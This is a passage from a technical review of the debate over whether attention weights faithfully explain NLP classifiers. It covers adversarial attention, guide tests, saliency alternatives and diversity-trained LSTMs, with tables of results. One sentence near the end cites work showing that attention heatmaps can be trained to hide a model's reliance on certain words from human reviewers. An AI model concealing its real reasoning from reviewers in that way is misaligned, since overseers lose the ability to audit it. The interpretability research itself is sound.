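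Wiegreffe and Pinter repeated this with many values of $\lambda$. For each dataset, the table lists pure imitation, then the adversary with the best F1 among those with a JSD above 0.4, then one of the most distant adversaries. TVD and JSD are averages over the test texts.

| Dataset | $\lambda$ | F1 | TVD | JSD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0 | 0.779 | 0.012 | 0.098 |
| Diabetes | 0.0002 | 0.775 | 0.015 | 0.409 |
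| Diabetes | 0.005 | 0.645 | 0.067 | 0.693 |
| Anemia | 0 | 0.936 | 0.008 | 0.056 |
| Anemia | 0.0005 | 0.942 | 0.017 | 0.481 |
| Anemia | 0.005 | 0.875 | 0.079 | 0.692 |
| SST | 0 | 0.816 | 0.032 | 0.075 |
| SST | 0.000525 | 0.823 | 0.036 | 0.514 |
| SST | 0.1 | 0.811 | 0.047 | 0.653 |
| IMDb | 0 | 0.906 | 0.011 | 0.043 |
| IMDb | 0.0008 | 0.906 | 0.014 | 0.405 |
| IMDb | 0.005 | 0.888 | 0.038 | 0.691 |

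To interpret the JSD values, suppose two sets of weights agree exactly on some words, and every other word has weight in only one set. Their JSD is then $\ln 2$ times the share of weight on which they disagree. The IMDb value of 0.405 would then mean that about 58% of the weight had moved to words that previously had none. With two classes, the TVD is the change in the predicted probability, which averaged 0.014 with the changed weights and 0.011 with imitation alone.

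Wiegreffe and Pinter plot TVD against JSD, and the shape of the curve matters more than any single point on it. If the predictions get worse as soon as the attention weights begin to change, the curve is concave and the weights are hard to manipulate, which they say in their slides supports using attention for faithful explanation. If the weights can change a lot before the predictions get worse, the curve is convex and supports Jain and Wallace.

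Most of the curves were convex. On IMDb, raising the JSD from 0.043 to 0.405 added 0.003 to the TVD, and raising it further to 0.691, almost the maximum, added another 0.024. On SST, the weights could move almost arbitrarily far with practically no increase in TVD, and the model with equal weights did better as an adversary than the models trained for the purpose. Diabetes was again different. The curve for its positive cases was nearly concave, and the most distant adversaries had a lower F1 (0.645) than the ordinary model with equal weights (0.706).

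Wiegreffe and Pinter acknowledge that the convex curves support the claim that attention is easy to manipulate, but they dispute how easy it is. The text-by-text search had found more distant weights than the trained adversaries did, with less change in the predictions, and they call its result "a considerable exaggeration". In an example they print, that search moves all the weight to one arbitrary word, whereas the trained adversary gives several words more than 0.1 each.

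Even so, the results support Jain and Wallace more than the reply's title suggests. On IMDb, a complete trained model whose attention has almost nothing in common with the original model's still reaches an F1 of 0.888. These adversaries also come from only one training method, and a better method might find some whose attention differs even more from the original. The SST results hint at this. Raising $\lambda$ from 0.00052 to 0.000525 increased the JSD from 0.150 to 0.514 while the TVD stayed at 0.036, as if training had settled into a different solution. However, Wiegreffe and Pinter picked the best training epoch for SST by its loss on the test set, which may make those adversaries look slightly better than they are.

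Training an adversary also tests something different from Jain and Wallace's original search, which kept the model fixed and changed only the attention weights. The adversary is a second model with its own encoder, and its weights may accurately reflect its own computation. Both models' weights could therefore be faithful, even though they differ and the predictions are the same. The adversary shows that the base model's weights are unfaithful only if models with the same predictions reach them in the same way, an assumption that Jacovi and Goldberg later made explicit.

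### The weights as guides for a simpler network

Wiegreffe and Pinter also checked whether the weights are useful outside the model that produced them. They replaced the LSTM and its attention module with a small context-free network, much like the averaging encoder. During both training and testing, this network averaged its vectors with weights that came from elsewhere, which Wiegreffe and Pinter call guides. For comparison, they also let the network learn its own weights. The F1 scores were:

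| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anemia | SST | IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the context-free network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Original LSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Trained adversary ($\lambda = 0.001$) | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

On all four datasets, the context-free network did better with the LSTM's weights than with weights it learned itself, and better with those than with equal weights. On Diabetes, the context-free network with the LSTM's weights also beat the LSTM with equal weights, by 0.753 to 0.706. The gain on SST is much less persuasive, since it is 0.012 over equal weights on a test set of about 1,700 sentences and could be chance.

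The adversary's weights were usually poor guides. On IMDb, the network scored only 0.700 with them, compared with 0.863 with equal weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter take this as evidence that the adversarial weights are not equivalent to the original ones, and that ordinary training teaches the attention module something meaningful about how words relate to labels. On Diabetes, though, the adversarial weights were more useful than equal ones.

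Anemia is the only dataset where the adversary's weights were as good as the LSTM's. Wiegreffe and Pinter point out that most of its cases are positive, and that positive cases tend to contain a few indicative words that would be hard for an adversary to replace. They add that the Anemia adversary stayed closer to the base model, with a JSD of about 0.58, compared with more than 0.61 for the others.

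The class imbalance makes high scores easier on this dataset, because labelling every patient positive would give an F1 of about 0.78. But a JSD of 0.58 is 83% of the maximum. Taken at face value, Anemia has two very different sets of weights that are equally informative, which is the situation that troubled Jain and Wallace. However, the adversary could have kept its weights on the informative words in the positive cases and moved them mainly in the negative ones, which would be less troubling and would not be visible in the average.

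A good guide score may not show that the LSTM's weights explain it faithfully, because a faithful explanation is about one particular model, and a word can be a good sign of the label without that model having relied on it. Wiegreffe and Pinter themselves write that the weights encode "some measure of token importance which is not model-dependent". In the review that calls the film a waste of time, the LSTM may give "waste" a heavy weight but draw mostly on information from "leave the theater" that is contained in the vector for "waste". The context-free network, given the same weight, has only the word itself. If it also predicts a negative review, "waste" is evidence of a bad review, but the LSTM may still have used something else. In their slides, Wiegreffe and Pinter recommend guides for judging "token-output correlation", which is a more modest and more accurate description.

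Guides can score well even when the highlighted words are uninformative about the film. An attention module could put all its weight on "the" in every review the LSTM classifies as positive, and on "a" in every review it classifies as negative. The context-free network would quickly learn this code and reproduce the LSTM's predictions. Ordinary training gives a module no particular reason to develop such a code, so the LSTM's weights probably do fall on informative words. But the F1 score alone cannot rule out such a code, because the LSTM has read the whole text before it computes the weights.

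The adversary's poor performance is also partly a result of its training. Its loss favours words that the base model gave little weight, whether or not they are informative. If a text had a second set of equally informative words, the loss would not favour them over useless ones. The adversary's failure as a guide therefore suggests that the base model's words were informative, but it doesn't rule out another good set.

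With $\lambda = 0.001$, the IMDb adversary classifies reviews as well as the base model does, with an F1 of 0.905, but the context-free network reaches only 0.700 when it uses the adversary's weights. So a BiLSTM can predict well with its attention on words that are poor evidence by themselves. Either the encoder has carried the evidence to those positions, or some lightly weighted positions have vectors large enough to decide the outcome. A heatmap of this model would mislead anyone who read it as a list of important words, as Jain and Wallace feared. The guide test detects this problem, so it is a useful check for bad heatmaps, although a good score doesn't prove that a heatmap is reliable.

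### Exclusivity and the two standards

The objection that attention is only "an" explanation is stronger for some uses of an explanation than for others. Wiegreffe and Pinter read Jain and Wallace as requiring each prediction to have only one correct explanation, or a few closely related ones.

This requirement doesn't apply to plausible explanations, since several different accounts of one decision can all convince people. Wiegreffe and Pinter cite the AI researcher Mark Riedl, who values machine rationales because they resemble the way people justify past actions, with a story that makes sense but may not match what went on in the brain. Only human judges can establish whether an attention heatmap is convincing in this way. Neither Jain and Wallace nor Wiegreffe and Pinter used human judges, and the latter left human evaluation to future work. Wiegreffe and Pinter's objection means that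 the 2019 experiments don't refute the claim that heatmaps are plausible, but it doesn't establish that the claim is true.

Wiegreffe and Pinter concede most of the argument about faithful explanations. They accept that the exclusivity criterion is well defined here, and that if a model can produce very different attention weights for the same prediction, analysing its attention does not reveal how it gets from input to output. In their slides, they name exclusive explanations as a mark of faithful explainability. They conclude in the paper that the adversarial results "should provide pause" to researchers who look to attention for "one true, faithful interpretation" of how their model links inputs to outputs.

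This may concede slightly too much, because a heatmap can support two different statements. The first is that the model gave the vector at "waste" a weight of, say, 0.6. This is true whatever adversarial weights can be found, because the model never used them. The second is that the prediction was negative because of that weight. Adversarial weights do matter to this statement, since they show that the model would have made the same prediction without that weight.

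Much of the dispute comes from confusing these statements. Wiegreffe and Pinter defend the descriptive one, arguing that attention offers partial transparency because it gives people an easily understandable weighting of the model's internal vectors. Jain and Wallace attack the causal one, which has to be true for a heatmap to show why a model gave a patient a certain diagnosis.

Even a causal explanation need not attribute a prediction exclusively to one word. If a review contains both "waste" and "awful", and either would be enough for a negative prediction, removing one leaves the prediction negative. An explanation that showed only "waste" would be correct but incomplete.

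### The exchange between the two pairs

The debate began with a 2019 post on Medium in which Pinter set out the early objections. Jain and Wallace took an active part in the online discussion that followed, and on 8 May 2019 they posted a revised version of their paper, in which they thanked Pinter and Wiegreffe.

In the revised version, Jain and Wallace admit limits concerning unlikely weights and multiple explanations, which correspond closely to the two objections. They kept their title and main conclusions. They had therefore already qualified some of the claims that Wiegreffe and Pinter addressed in their full reply, presented at the EMNLP conference later that year.

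Wiegreffe and Pinter thank Jain and Wallace for their engagement and for the quality of their code, which made it quick to reproduce and modify the experiments. The reply's tests need little enough computing for others to repeat them. Wiegreffe and Pinter estimate that they trained models about 250 times, for between ten minutes and two hours each, nearly always on a single graphics processor.

Wiegreffe and Pinter's 2020 summary for lay readers is milder than their paper's title might suggest. They say that very different attention weights can give the same prediction, but that such cases are not necessarily as common as others had claimed. How well attention works as a faithful explanation depends on the task and dataset, so they warn against a "one-size-fits-all stance" and encourage researchers to test their own models.

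The evidence on both sides was narrow. Wiegreffe and Pinter ran their adversarial and guide tests on four English datasets with two classes each, and left question answering and natural language inference for future work. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) observes that neither side has definitive theoretical support and that both rely mainly on experiments. Whether very different attention weights can give the same prediction depends on the vectors a particular encoder has learned, so experiments on a few trained classifiers cannot settle the question for attention in general.

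Within those limits, the two pairs agreed on a good deal. Both accepted that attention in BiLSTM classifiers agrees only weakly with gradients, and that on some tasks very different weights can accompany almost the same prediction. Both also found that attention was much harder to manipulate for patients with diabetes than for patients without it. In 2020 all four researchers co-wrote a paper on models that must predict from an extracted rationale alone.

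## The case for using other methods instead of attention

Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed four tests for deciding whether attention explains a particular model. Several critics still objected to using attention as an explanation. Some argued that better tools for finding the important words already exist, and others that attention weights cannot provide a causal explanation.

### What people want from a heatmap

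*The elephant in the interpretability room* (Bastings and Filippova, 2020) begins with the purpose of attention heatmaps. In many of the papers it discusses, the goal, sometimes unstated, is to find out which input words mattered most to a prediction. The user is typically a developer who wants to understand the model and perhaps improve it. This user needs a faithful explanation more than a plausible one, because the model may not work as a person would expect.

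With this goal and this user, they write, "it is impossible to make an argument in favor of using attention". Saliency methods serve the goal directly. They typically cover the whole computation, from the vectors of the words to the output, whereas an attention weight belongs to a single step, after the encoder has mixed the words. Bastings and Filippova also find it ironic that researchers evaluated attention by comparing it with gradients. If gradients are good enough to serve as the standard, a developer could simply use the gradients. (Jain and Wallace did not treat gradients as a ground truth, so this is a little unfair to them.)

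Convenience is also a weak argument for using attention. Attention weights need only one forward pass through the network, but many saliency methods add only one backward pass, and computing a gradient takes one line of code. Bastings and Filippova also cite a 2019 study of translation, the task where attention heatmaps began, in which Ding, Xu and Koehn found that saliency methods aligned words better than attention did.

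### Gradient times input and integrated gradients

Bastings and Filippova distinguish the sensitivity that a gradient measures from the effect that a word actually had. To estimate the effect, the method called gradient times input takes the dot product of the gradient and the vector:

$$\nabla_{x_t} f(x) \cdot x_t.$$

Here $f(x)$ is the model's output for the class of interest and $x_t$ is the vector of word $t$. Each word gets one number, which is positive if the word counts towards the class and negative if it counts against it.

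Jain and Wallace held the attention weights fixed when they computed gradients. The gradient here also includes a word's influence on those weights, so it accounts for every path by which the word affects the output, whereas an attention heatmap shows only the weight at each position.

Gradients have a weakness of their own, called saturation: a word can matter although its gradient is close to zero. Suppose a toy model detects a negative review by adding up strongly negative words, with an output that can't exceed 1. For a review that contains "waste" and "awful",

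$$f = \min(x_1 + x_2,\; 1),$$

where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are 1 because both words are present. The sum is 2, so a small change to either word leaves the output at 1. Both gradients are zero, and gradient times input gives both words a score of zero.

Integrated gradients avoid this by averaging the gradient along a path. The path begins at a baseline $b$, such as a text of all-zero vectors, and moves to the real text in $m$ equal steps:

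$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \nabla_{x_t} f\!\left(b + \tfrac{k}{m}(x - b)\right) \cdot (x_t - b_t).$$

In the toy model, the output rises from 0 to 1 over the first half of the path and then stays flat. Each word has a gradient of 1 for about half the steps, so it scores about 0.5. The two scores add up to 1, the difference between the output for the review and the output for the baseline. Deleting one word at a time would again have given both words a score of zero, since either word alone is enough for the prediction. But the scores depend on the baseline, which the developer has to choose.

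### Three explanations of one small model

Bastings and Filippova argued from the design of the methods. In *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability*, Gianluigi Lopardo, Frederic Precioso and Damien Garreau instead derived formulas for what different methods compute on the same model. Their model classifies texts as positive or negative using a single layer of transformer-style attention. The layer has several "heads", which compute attention in parallel, and the model averages their outputs.

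Each word has a vector $e_t$, which also encodes its position. From this the head computes a key $k_t = W_k e_t$ and a value $v_t = W_v e_t$. The attention weight depends on how well the key matches a query $q$, which belongs to a special marker that stands for the whole text:

$$\alpha_t = \frac{\exp(q^\top k_t/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_s \exp(q^\top k_s/\sqrt{d})}, \qquad f = \sum_t \alpha_t z_t, \qquad z_t = W_\ell v_t.$$

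Here $d$ is the length of a key and $W_\ell$ is the final layer. As in the BiLSTM classifier, the output is a weighted average of word scores $z_t$, and the model predicts "positive" if $f$ is above zero. The attention-based explanation of word $t$ is its weight $\alpha_t$ or, with several heads, the average or maximum of their weights.

The gradient with respect to the word's vector is

$$\nabla_{e_t} f = \alpha_t W_v^\top W_\ell^\top + \frac{\alpha_t}{\sqrt{d}}\,(z_t - f)\,W_k^\top q.$$

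The first term is the effect of changing the word's value while its weight stays the same. The second term arises because changing a word also changes how much attention it gets. Extra attention raises the output if the word's score is above the average $f$, and lowers it if it is below. Both terms contain $\alpha_t$, so gradients and attention correlate to some extent. But the gradient also reflects the values and the final layer, which the attention weight leaves out.

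The third method, LIME, makes many copies of the text in which a placeholder replaces randomly chosen words. It runs the model on each copy and fits a simple linear model that predicts the output from the words still present. A word's coefficient in that linear model is its importance. For long texts without repeated words, the coefficient is approximately

$$\beta_t \approx \frac{3}{2}\left(\alpha_t z_t - \alpha'_t z'_t\right),$$

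where $\alpha'_t$ and $z'_t$ are the weight and score of the placeholder at the same position. LIME therefore measures roughly what the word contributes to the output beyond what the placeholder would contribute. The formula matched LIME's real output closely on a review of 99 tokens (words or pieces of words), even though some of them were repeats.

Attention and LIME can explain the same prediction differently, as a made-up example shows. Suppose "good", "awful" and "movie" have attention weights of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4, and scores of 1, −3 and 0. The output is the weighted sum $0.3 - 0.9 + 0 = -0.6$, a negative prediction. An attention heatmap shades "movie" most heavily, although it contributes nothing, and shades "good" and "awful" equally, although they pull in opposite directions. If LIME replaces words with a placeholder that scores 0, and the attention weights stay fixed, it gives the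 three words 0.3, −0.9 and 0.

Lopardo and colleagues give a similar example from a real text. All the methods marked "questionable" as important, but only LIME and gradient times input marked it as negative. Only attention ranked "popular" as the most important word.

This model should suit attention well because, like Jain and Wallace's averaging models, it has no encoder that mixes the words before the attention step. Even so, the attention weight is only one of the two factors in the contribution $\alpha_t z_t$, so mixing between words is not the only reason that heatmaps mislead. The formula also suggests multiplying the weight by the score as a remedy. The result is therefore an argument against showing attention weights alone, but not against using them as part of an explanation.

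Lopardo and colleagues warn that their formulas may not apply to deeper networks. They checked one negative review in a classifier with six layers and six heads. The correlation between LIME's coefficients and the average attention in the first layer was −0.42, or 0.67 when they ignored the coefficients' signs. This fits the idea that attention tracks the size of a word's effect but not its direction, though one review is very little evidence.

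### Words that count against the prediction

Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, measured how often explanations get the direction wrong. They took the word (or image region) $x^*$ with the largest score, ignoring its sign, removed it, and computed the fall in the probability of the predicted class $\hat{y}$:

$$\Delta C = f(x)_{\hat{y}} - f(x \setminus x^*)_{\hat{y}}.$$

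If the word's score is positive, removing the word should lower the probability, so $\Delta C$ should be positive too. A violation occurs when the score and $\Delta C$ have opposite signs. Attention weights are never negative, so attention fails the test whenever removing the word with the most attention raises the probability.

They ran the test with three ways of removing a word and averaged the results over several datasets and models. The simpler models in the table are mostly text classifiers with an LSTM or convolutional encoder, and the transformers answer questions about images. The figures are the share of cases with a violation:

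| Explanation | Simpler models | Transformers |
|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.425 | 0.468 |
| Attention weights | 0.309 | 0.454 |
| Gradient times input | 0.121 | 0.501 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.095 | 0.419 |
| Attention times its gradient | 0.069 | 0.287 |

In the simpler models, the item with the most attention counted against the prediction in 31% of cases. With integrated gradients, the top-ranked item did so in fewer than 10%, which supports Bastings and Filippova's advice. In one printed example, a restaurant review contains both "good service" and "horrible garbage". The model predicts a negative rating, but attention can only shade both phrases in the same colour, without showing which one supports the prediction.

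The best method in the simpler models multiplies each attention weight by the gradient of the output with respect to that weight. In the small model above, that gradient is $z_t$ if we treat the weights as free to vary, so the product is the contribution $\alpha_t z_t$.

Liu and colleagues attribute much of attention's failure to the missing sign. They tested this by multiplying the weights by only the sign of the gradient, and separately by only its size. On AG News, violations fell from 28% to 18% with the sign alone, 7% with the size alone, and 3% with both. On Yelp reviews, they fell from 31% to 16% with the sign and 15% with the size. The missing sign can't be the whole problem, because using only the gradient's size reduced violations even though the scores were still never negative. Those scores often rank a different word first, and that word more often supports the prediction.

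The test is strict in that it counts a tiny rise in confidence as a violation, just like a large one. One could also object that a single-colour heatmap doesn't indicate whether a word supported or opposed the prediction, a reading Serrano and Smith allowed for. But someone who sees "waste" highlighted next to a negative prediction will naturally assume the word supported it, and the test measures how often that assumption would be wrong.

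Some saliency scores have the same limitation. People often reduce each word's gradient to its length, which is never negative either. The argument about direction therefore favours gradient times input, integrated gradients and LIME over attention, but not every score based on gradients.

### Surgical interventions

In *Why Attention is Not Explanation*, Grimsley, Mayfield and Bursten (2020) use the philosophy of science to reach a broader conclusion. They apply philosopher James Woodward's interventionist account, which holds that a causal explanation must answer a "what-if-things-had-been-different question". On this account, showing that one thing causes another requires changing the first and seeing whether the second changes.

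The intervention also has to be surgical, meaning that it changes the supposed cause while holding other relevant variables fixed. In the simplest example from Grimsley, Mayfield and Bursten, A influences C both directly and through B. If B changes along with A, the experimenter can't tell how much of the change in C came directly from A, so B has to stay fixed. In a more complicated system, D influences H only through a series of other variables. Holding all of those fixed would block D's influence altogether, so they conclude that no surgical intervention can explain the relationship between D and H.

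Grimsley and colleagues treat the experiments by Jain and Wallace and by Serrano and Smith as attempts at intervention, since both pairs changed attention weights and recorded the output. They argue that neither attempt was surgical, because attention comes at the end of a long computation, its weights don't relate consistently to the input words, and some of the variables that matter are in earlier layers. They think Wiegreffe and Pinter implicitly made the same point when they objected to detaching the weights from the rest of the model. Wiegreffe and Pinter used that objection to defend attention, but Grimsley and colleagues think it counts against attention. They argue that if nobody can intervene surgically on the weights, nobody can establish that the weights caused the prediction, so attention is not a causal explanation "by definition".

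Critics of attention as explanation worry that heatmaps will mislead people, because they look causal and give a sense of understanding. Someone trying to reverse an unfavourable decision may waste effort on the highlighted factors, and developers may waste it on improving the wrong thing.

The argument probably proves too much. Jain and Wallace changed only the attention weights of the BiLSTM classifier, so their result shows what the model would have predicted with other weights. The example of D and H also seems to set too strict a requirement. A light switch works only through the current in a wire, but we can establish that the switch controls the lamp without holding the current fixed. Philosophers usually read Woodward's condition to mean that an intervention must not influence the outcome by a route that bypasses the supposed cause, though it may act through intermediate steps.

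A narrower version of the argument holds. To find out whether the word "waste" mattered, one has to change that word, because changing the attention weights only shows what the weights do. Deleting or replacing a word is also a much clearer case of a surgical intervention, since the experimenter controls the input completely. On this reading, the interventionist account favours some of the methods that Bastings and Filippova recommend.

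Grimsley and colleagues instead urge researchers to look for explanations that aren't causal, such as mathematical ones. For example, the layout of Königsberg's bridges, not something that stopped the walkers, explains why nobody could cross every bridge exactly once in a single walk through the city. Grimsley and colleagues don't work out such an explanation for an actual network.

### Failures of the alternatives

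Bastings and Filippova, who recommend saliency methods over attention, admit that these methods have several problems. Methods that delete words can produce text unlike anything in the training data, so the predicted probability may fall because the text is strange rather than because an important word is missing. LIME has a similar problem because it runs the model on texts full of placeholders. Bastings and Filippova also cite work that found some saliency methods unreliable. Different saliency methods often disagree with each other, so the advice to use saliency also needs to specify which method.

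Liu and colleagues' results for transformers are a stronger reason for caution. Gradient times input got the direction wrong in 50% of cases, slightly more often than random scores and attention weights. Integrated gradients got it wrong in 42% of cases, compared with 45% for attention. The clear advantage these methods had in the simpler models had almost disappeared. A method that combines attention with gradients across all layers had the lowest error rate of all those tested on transformers, at 21%. Both transformers were built to answer questions about images, so the figures may not hold for models that read only text.

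In *ICE*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) compared attention with a gradient method in seven language models. For each text, they kept the 20% of tokens that the explanation ranked highest, deleted the rest, and measured how much of the original prediction remained. They then did the same with 50 random token sets of equal size. The win rate is the share of random sets that the explanation beat, so an explanation no better than chance should score about 50%.

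On short sentences from film reviews, attention had a higher win rate than the gradient method in all seven models. Across four English datasets, the gradient method did worse than random in 14 of 28 combinations of model and dataset, compared with 4 for attention. The gradient method often gave the highest scores to function words at the start of a sentence. For "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie", it highlighted "a" and "movie", while attention highlighted "gorgeous" and "seductive".

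However, the outcome could depend on how Basu and Chakraborty removed the other words. When they deleted the words for one Llama model on natural language inference, attention had a win rate of 86%, just above the gradient method's 84%. When they instead filled the gaps with words from other texts, attention's win rate fell to 43%, while the gradient method's stayed at 83%. They also tested only one gradient method, so their findings don't show that saliency methods in general are unfaithful. But the findings undermine the assumption that replacing attention with gradients will give a more faithful explanation.

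Some recent work combines attention with other methods. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, use attention as part of a new method for language models, though they cite the 2019 critics for the view that raw attention is not always faithful. For each word, they multiply a score derived from attention by the word's value and by the gradient of the output. This resembles the contribution $\alpha_t z_t$, except that they set negative results to zero and so lose the direction again. Their method did well in tests that removed the highlighted words, but no method was consistently best in tests that kept them.

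### Questions other than which words mattered

Bastings and Filippova's argument applies to a particular goal and user, and they accept that attention may be useful for other goals and users. Some researchers want to know what the attention mechanism itself does, such as what each head in a transformer does. Scores for the input words can't show this. Wiegreffe and Pinter's defence of attention as partial transparency also concerns a step inside the model rather than the total effect of each word.

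An end user may also have different needs from a developer. Bastings and Filippova mention a 2019 study by Strout and colleagues in which heatmaps helped people finish a task faster. But those heatmaps came from attention trained with additional supervision. Ordinary attention, the kind disputed in 2019, helped people less, so the study gives little support to most of the heatmaps in use. Heatmaps can also mislead someone checking whether a model relies on improper reasons. Pruthi and colleagues found in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations* (2019) that attention heatmaps can hide a model's reliance on certain words from human reviewers.

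A list of important words isn't always enough for a developer either. Bastings and Filippova concede that a set of scores for separate words counts as an explanation "only in a very narrow sense". If a review calls a film "not bad", even accurate scores for each word wouldn't show that the model had used "not" to reverse the meaning of "bad". Some methods extend integrated gradients to pairs of words, which would help in this case. But Bastings and Filippova doubt that anyone can fully understand a deep network's prediction by looking only at its input.

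## The case that attention explains some models, or can be made to

Most of the evidence against attention as explanation comes from classifiers that process a single text with an LSTM. Some researchers tested attention on other tasks and found that predictions depended on it much more. Others rebuilt the LSTM classifier so that a large weight on a word would mean what heatmap readers take it to mean.

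### Single texts, paired texts and translation

In *Attention Interpretability Across NLP Tasks*, Vashishth, Upadhyay and colleagues (2019) trained attention models to classify single texts, translate between English and German, and handle pairs of texts, either by deciding whether a premise implies a hypothesis or by answering a question about a passage. They shuffled the attention weights or made them all equal. They tested equal weights both throughout training and only after a model had trained with ordinary attention.

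The table gives the original score and the change in points. The score is accuracy, except for translation, where it is BLEU, a measure of overlap with a reference translation.

| Dataset | Original score | Equal weights throughout | Equal weights after training | Shuffled after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb | 90.7 | −0.8 | −6.3 | −5.1 |
| Yelp | 66.7 | −0.5 | −6.3 | −7.8 |
| AG News | 96.4 | −0.1 | −0.7 | −0.9 |
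| SNLI (pairs) | 75.7 | −41.8 | −42.9 | −41.0 |
| CNN (pairs) | 63.4 | −30.8 | −55.9 | −54.8 |
| Multi30k (translation) | 31.3 | −10.4 | −29.4 | −29.7 |

On tasks with a single input text, networks trained with equal attention weights did almost as well as networks with learned attention, which agrees with Wiegreffe and Pinter's test. But setting the weights equal after a network had trained with learned attention lowered its score on IMDb by 6.3 points. So a network may rely on its attention even when the task doesn't require it.

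Vashishth and colleagues compare single-text attention to a gate, a component that scales each vector according to that vector's own content. With only one text, a position's score depends only on the vector there, while in the paired tasks it also depends on the other text. Vashishth and colleagues conclude that the weights in single-text classifiers do not reflect the reasoning behind a prediction. This doesn't follow from the comparison alone, because a gate that let "waste" through and held back everything else would show exactly what the classifier had used. The small losses in the table are better evidence for their conclusion.

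The large losses on paired texts occur because equal weights remove one text's influence on the prediction. On SNLI, equal weights reduce accuracy to 33.9%, about what guessing among three answers would achieve. The model's final layer receives only the weighted average of the premise's vectors, so the hypothesis can affect the prediction only by changing the weights. In question answering, too, one of the two texts reaches the final layer only through the weights.

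Attention is therefore essential to these models, but a heatmap may still be a poor guide to which words matter. On SNLI, the heatmap covers only the premise, although the answer depends just as much on the hypothesis. On the second bAbI task, Jain and Wallace found little or no agreement between attention and gradients in a BiLSTM.

Vashishth and colleagues also compared the effect of removing the position with the largest attention weight with the effect of removing a random one. The difference was small on single texts, even when the two weights were far apart, but substantial on paired texts and in translation.

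They also asked people whether the three words with the most attention weight were relevant to the prediction. With the original weights, people said yes for 84% of the IMDb samples and 98.5% of the bAbI samples. With shuffled weights, the highlighted words seldom made sense, but the IMDb model still predicted correctly in 84% of those samples, compared with 24% for the bAbI model. The IMDb heatmaps were therefore plausible even though the model's predictions hardly depended on the attention weights.

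The model's architecture matters as well as the type of task. In BERT, a widely used transformer, shuffling the attention weights also seriously hurt performance on single-text tasks. BERT has no LSTM to carry information from word to word, so its positions can exchange information only through attention. Similarly, attention was the hypothesis's only route to the output in the SNLI model.

In *Is Attention Explanation?* (2022), a survey of the debate, Bibal, Cardon and colleagues accept that attention can explain models on some tasks, and they consider syntax the clearest case. Clark and colleagues found heads in BERT that link verbs with their direct objects, or nouns with their determiners, and Vig and Belinkov found heads in GPT-2 that specialize in particular parts of speech. Bibal and colleagues class these findings as global explanations, which describe how a model behaves in general.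 The 2019 dispute was about local explanations, which account for one prediction. Knowing that a head links verbs with their objects doesn't explain why the model classified a particular review as negative.

Bibal and colleagues also observe that most contributors to the debate tested one or two tasks of their own choice, with different encoders and word vectors. This makes it hard to tell whether two results conflict or concern different models.

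### Training an LSTM's vectors apart

Mohankumar, Nema and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models*, trace the trouble with LSTM classifiers to vectors that point in nearly the same direction. If all the $h_t$ are alike, their weighted average is much the same whatever the weights. To measure the likeness, they compute the cosine of the angle between each vector and the average vector $\bar{h}$ of the text, then take the mean:

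$$\text{conicity} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\cos(h_t, \bar{h}).$$

Vectors that all point the same way have a conicity of 1. The conicity of the LSTM's vectors ranged from 0.43 to 0.77 across the datasets. On IMDb it was 0.69, compared with 0.08 for vectors with random directions.

On Yelp, punctuation also received 28.6% of the attention despite making up only 11.0% of the tokens. Mohankumar and colleagues suggest that each token's vector may summarize the whole context instead of representing that token.

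Conicity can't be the full explanation, because nearly parallel vectors can still support opposite predictions. The vectors (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a conicity above 0.99, but a final layer that ignores the first number and multiplies the second by 2 would give them scores of 2 and −2. The attention weights would then matter a great deal. The Diabetes dataset may be a real example. Its conicity was 0.61, higher than Yelp's or Anemia's, yet shuffling the attention weights had a large effect on its positive cases in Jain and Wallace's experiments. Those experiments used a BiLSTM, however, not the one-directional LSTM used here.

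Mohankumar and colleagues tried two remedies. Their Orthogonal LSTM removes the part of each new vector that points along the mean of the earlier ones. Their Diversity LSTM keeps the ordinary network but adds a constant multiple of conicity to the training loss, to encourage vectors with different directions. Each cell in the table gives the ordinary LSTM's value, then the Diversity LSTM's.

| Dataset | Conicity | Accuracy (%) | Correlation of attention with gradients |
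|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb | 0.69, 0.08 | 89.5, 88.5 | 0.80, 0.89 |
| Yelp | 0.53, 0.06 | 95.6, 95.4 | 0.55, 0.79 |
| Diabetes | 0.61, 0.08 | 92.3, 92.0 | 0.65, 0.76 |
| SNLI | 0.56, 0.12 | 78.2, 77.0 | 0.58, 0.51 |
| CNN | 0.45, 0.06 | 63.1, 58.2 | 0.58, 0.75 |

The correlation here is Pearson's, which compares the sizes of the scores, so unimportant words affect it less than they affect Kendall's τ. It rose on every dataset except SNLI, by about 65% on average. Accuracy fell slightly on most datasets, but by almost five points on CNN.

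They also repeated Serrano and Smith's test, removing vectors in order of attention until the decision flipped. On several datasets, the ordinary LSTM's decision flipped only after a large share of the vectors was removed, while both new models' decisions flipped much sooner. Shuffling the attention weights also changed the new models' outputs more than the ordinary LSTM's.

The training method partly guarantees some of these gains, because shuffling the attention weights usually changes the weighted average of the vectors more when the vectors point in different directions. A distinctive vector also need not represent its own word. The vector at "was" could differ from all the others and still carry the information about "waste".

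Another test is more informative because it concerns words. Mohankumar and colleagues trained a separate extractor to pick a small set of words from which the model could still predict well. On IMDb, these words received 47% of the attention in the ordinary LSTM and 76% in the Diversity LSTM, even though the Diversity LSTM's set was smaller. On Amazon reviews, the share rose only from 35% to 40%, and the Diversity LSTM's set was larger.

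The Diversity LSTM's heatmaps were also more plausible. On Yelp, its attention to punctuation fell to 3.1%. Fifteen computer science graduates compared heatmaps from the two models and preferred the Diversity LSTM's in 72.3% of the Yelp samples and 62.2% of the SNLI samples.

### Tying attention to the words

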